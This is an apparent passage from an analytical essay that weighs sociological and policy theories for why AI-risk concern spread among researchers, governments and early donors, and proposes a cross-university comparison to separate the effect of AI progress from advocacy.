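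Frickel and Gross's theory best explains what happened among researchers. Kingdon's conditions also predict that researchers would reject an unworkable proposal, but they don't explain why the advocates had so few chances to present it or why it mattered who was speaking. Kingdon's and Haas's theories explain what happened in governments about equally well. Kingdon's draws attention to Sunak's political motives and Wiener's bill, while Haas's explains why a warning from Hinton counted for more than one from Yudkowsky.

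None of the theories explains the early donors very well. The most likely explanation is that donors such as Thiel could act on their own opinions. An institute that had only a few salaries to pay could survive on a handful of such donors, even if nearly everyone else who heard the argument rejected it.

We could make any history look orderly by choosing a different theory for each audience after seeing the result, so a good fit would not by itself show that the theories explain what happened. An alternative to all of them is that people took AI risk more seriously because AI got better.

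Comparing universities is one way to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of advocacy. If better AI was the main cause, interest in safety research should have risen at about the same time in similar computer science departments everywhere. If recruitment mattered, interest should have risen earlier and further at universities with a club, a conference or a professor such as Russell. A fair comparison would need to measure interest before the clubs began, because students tend to start clubs where people are already interested.
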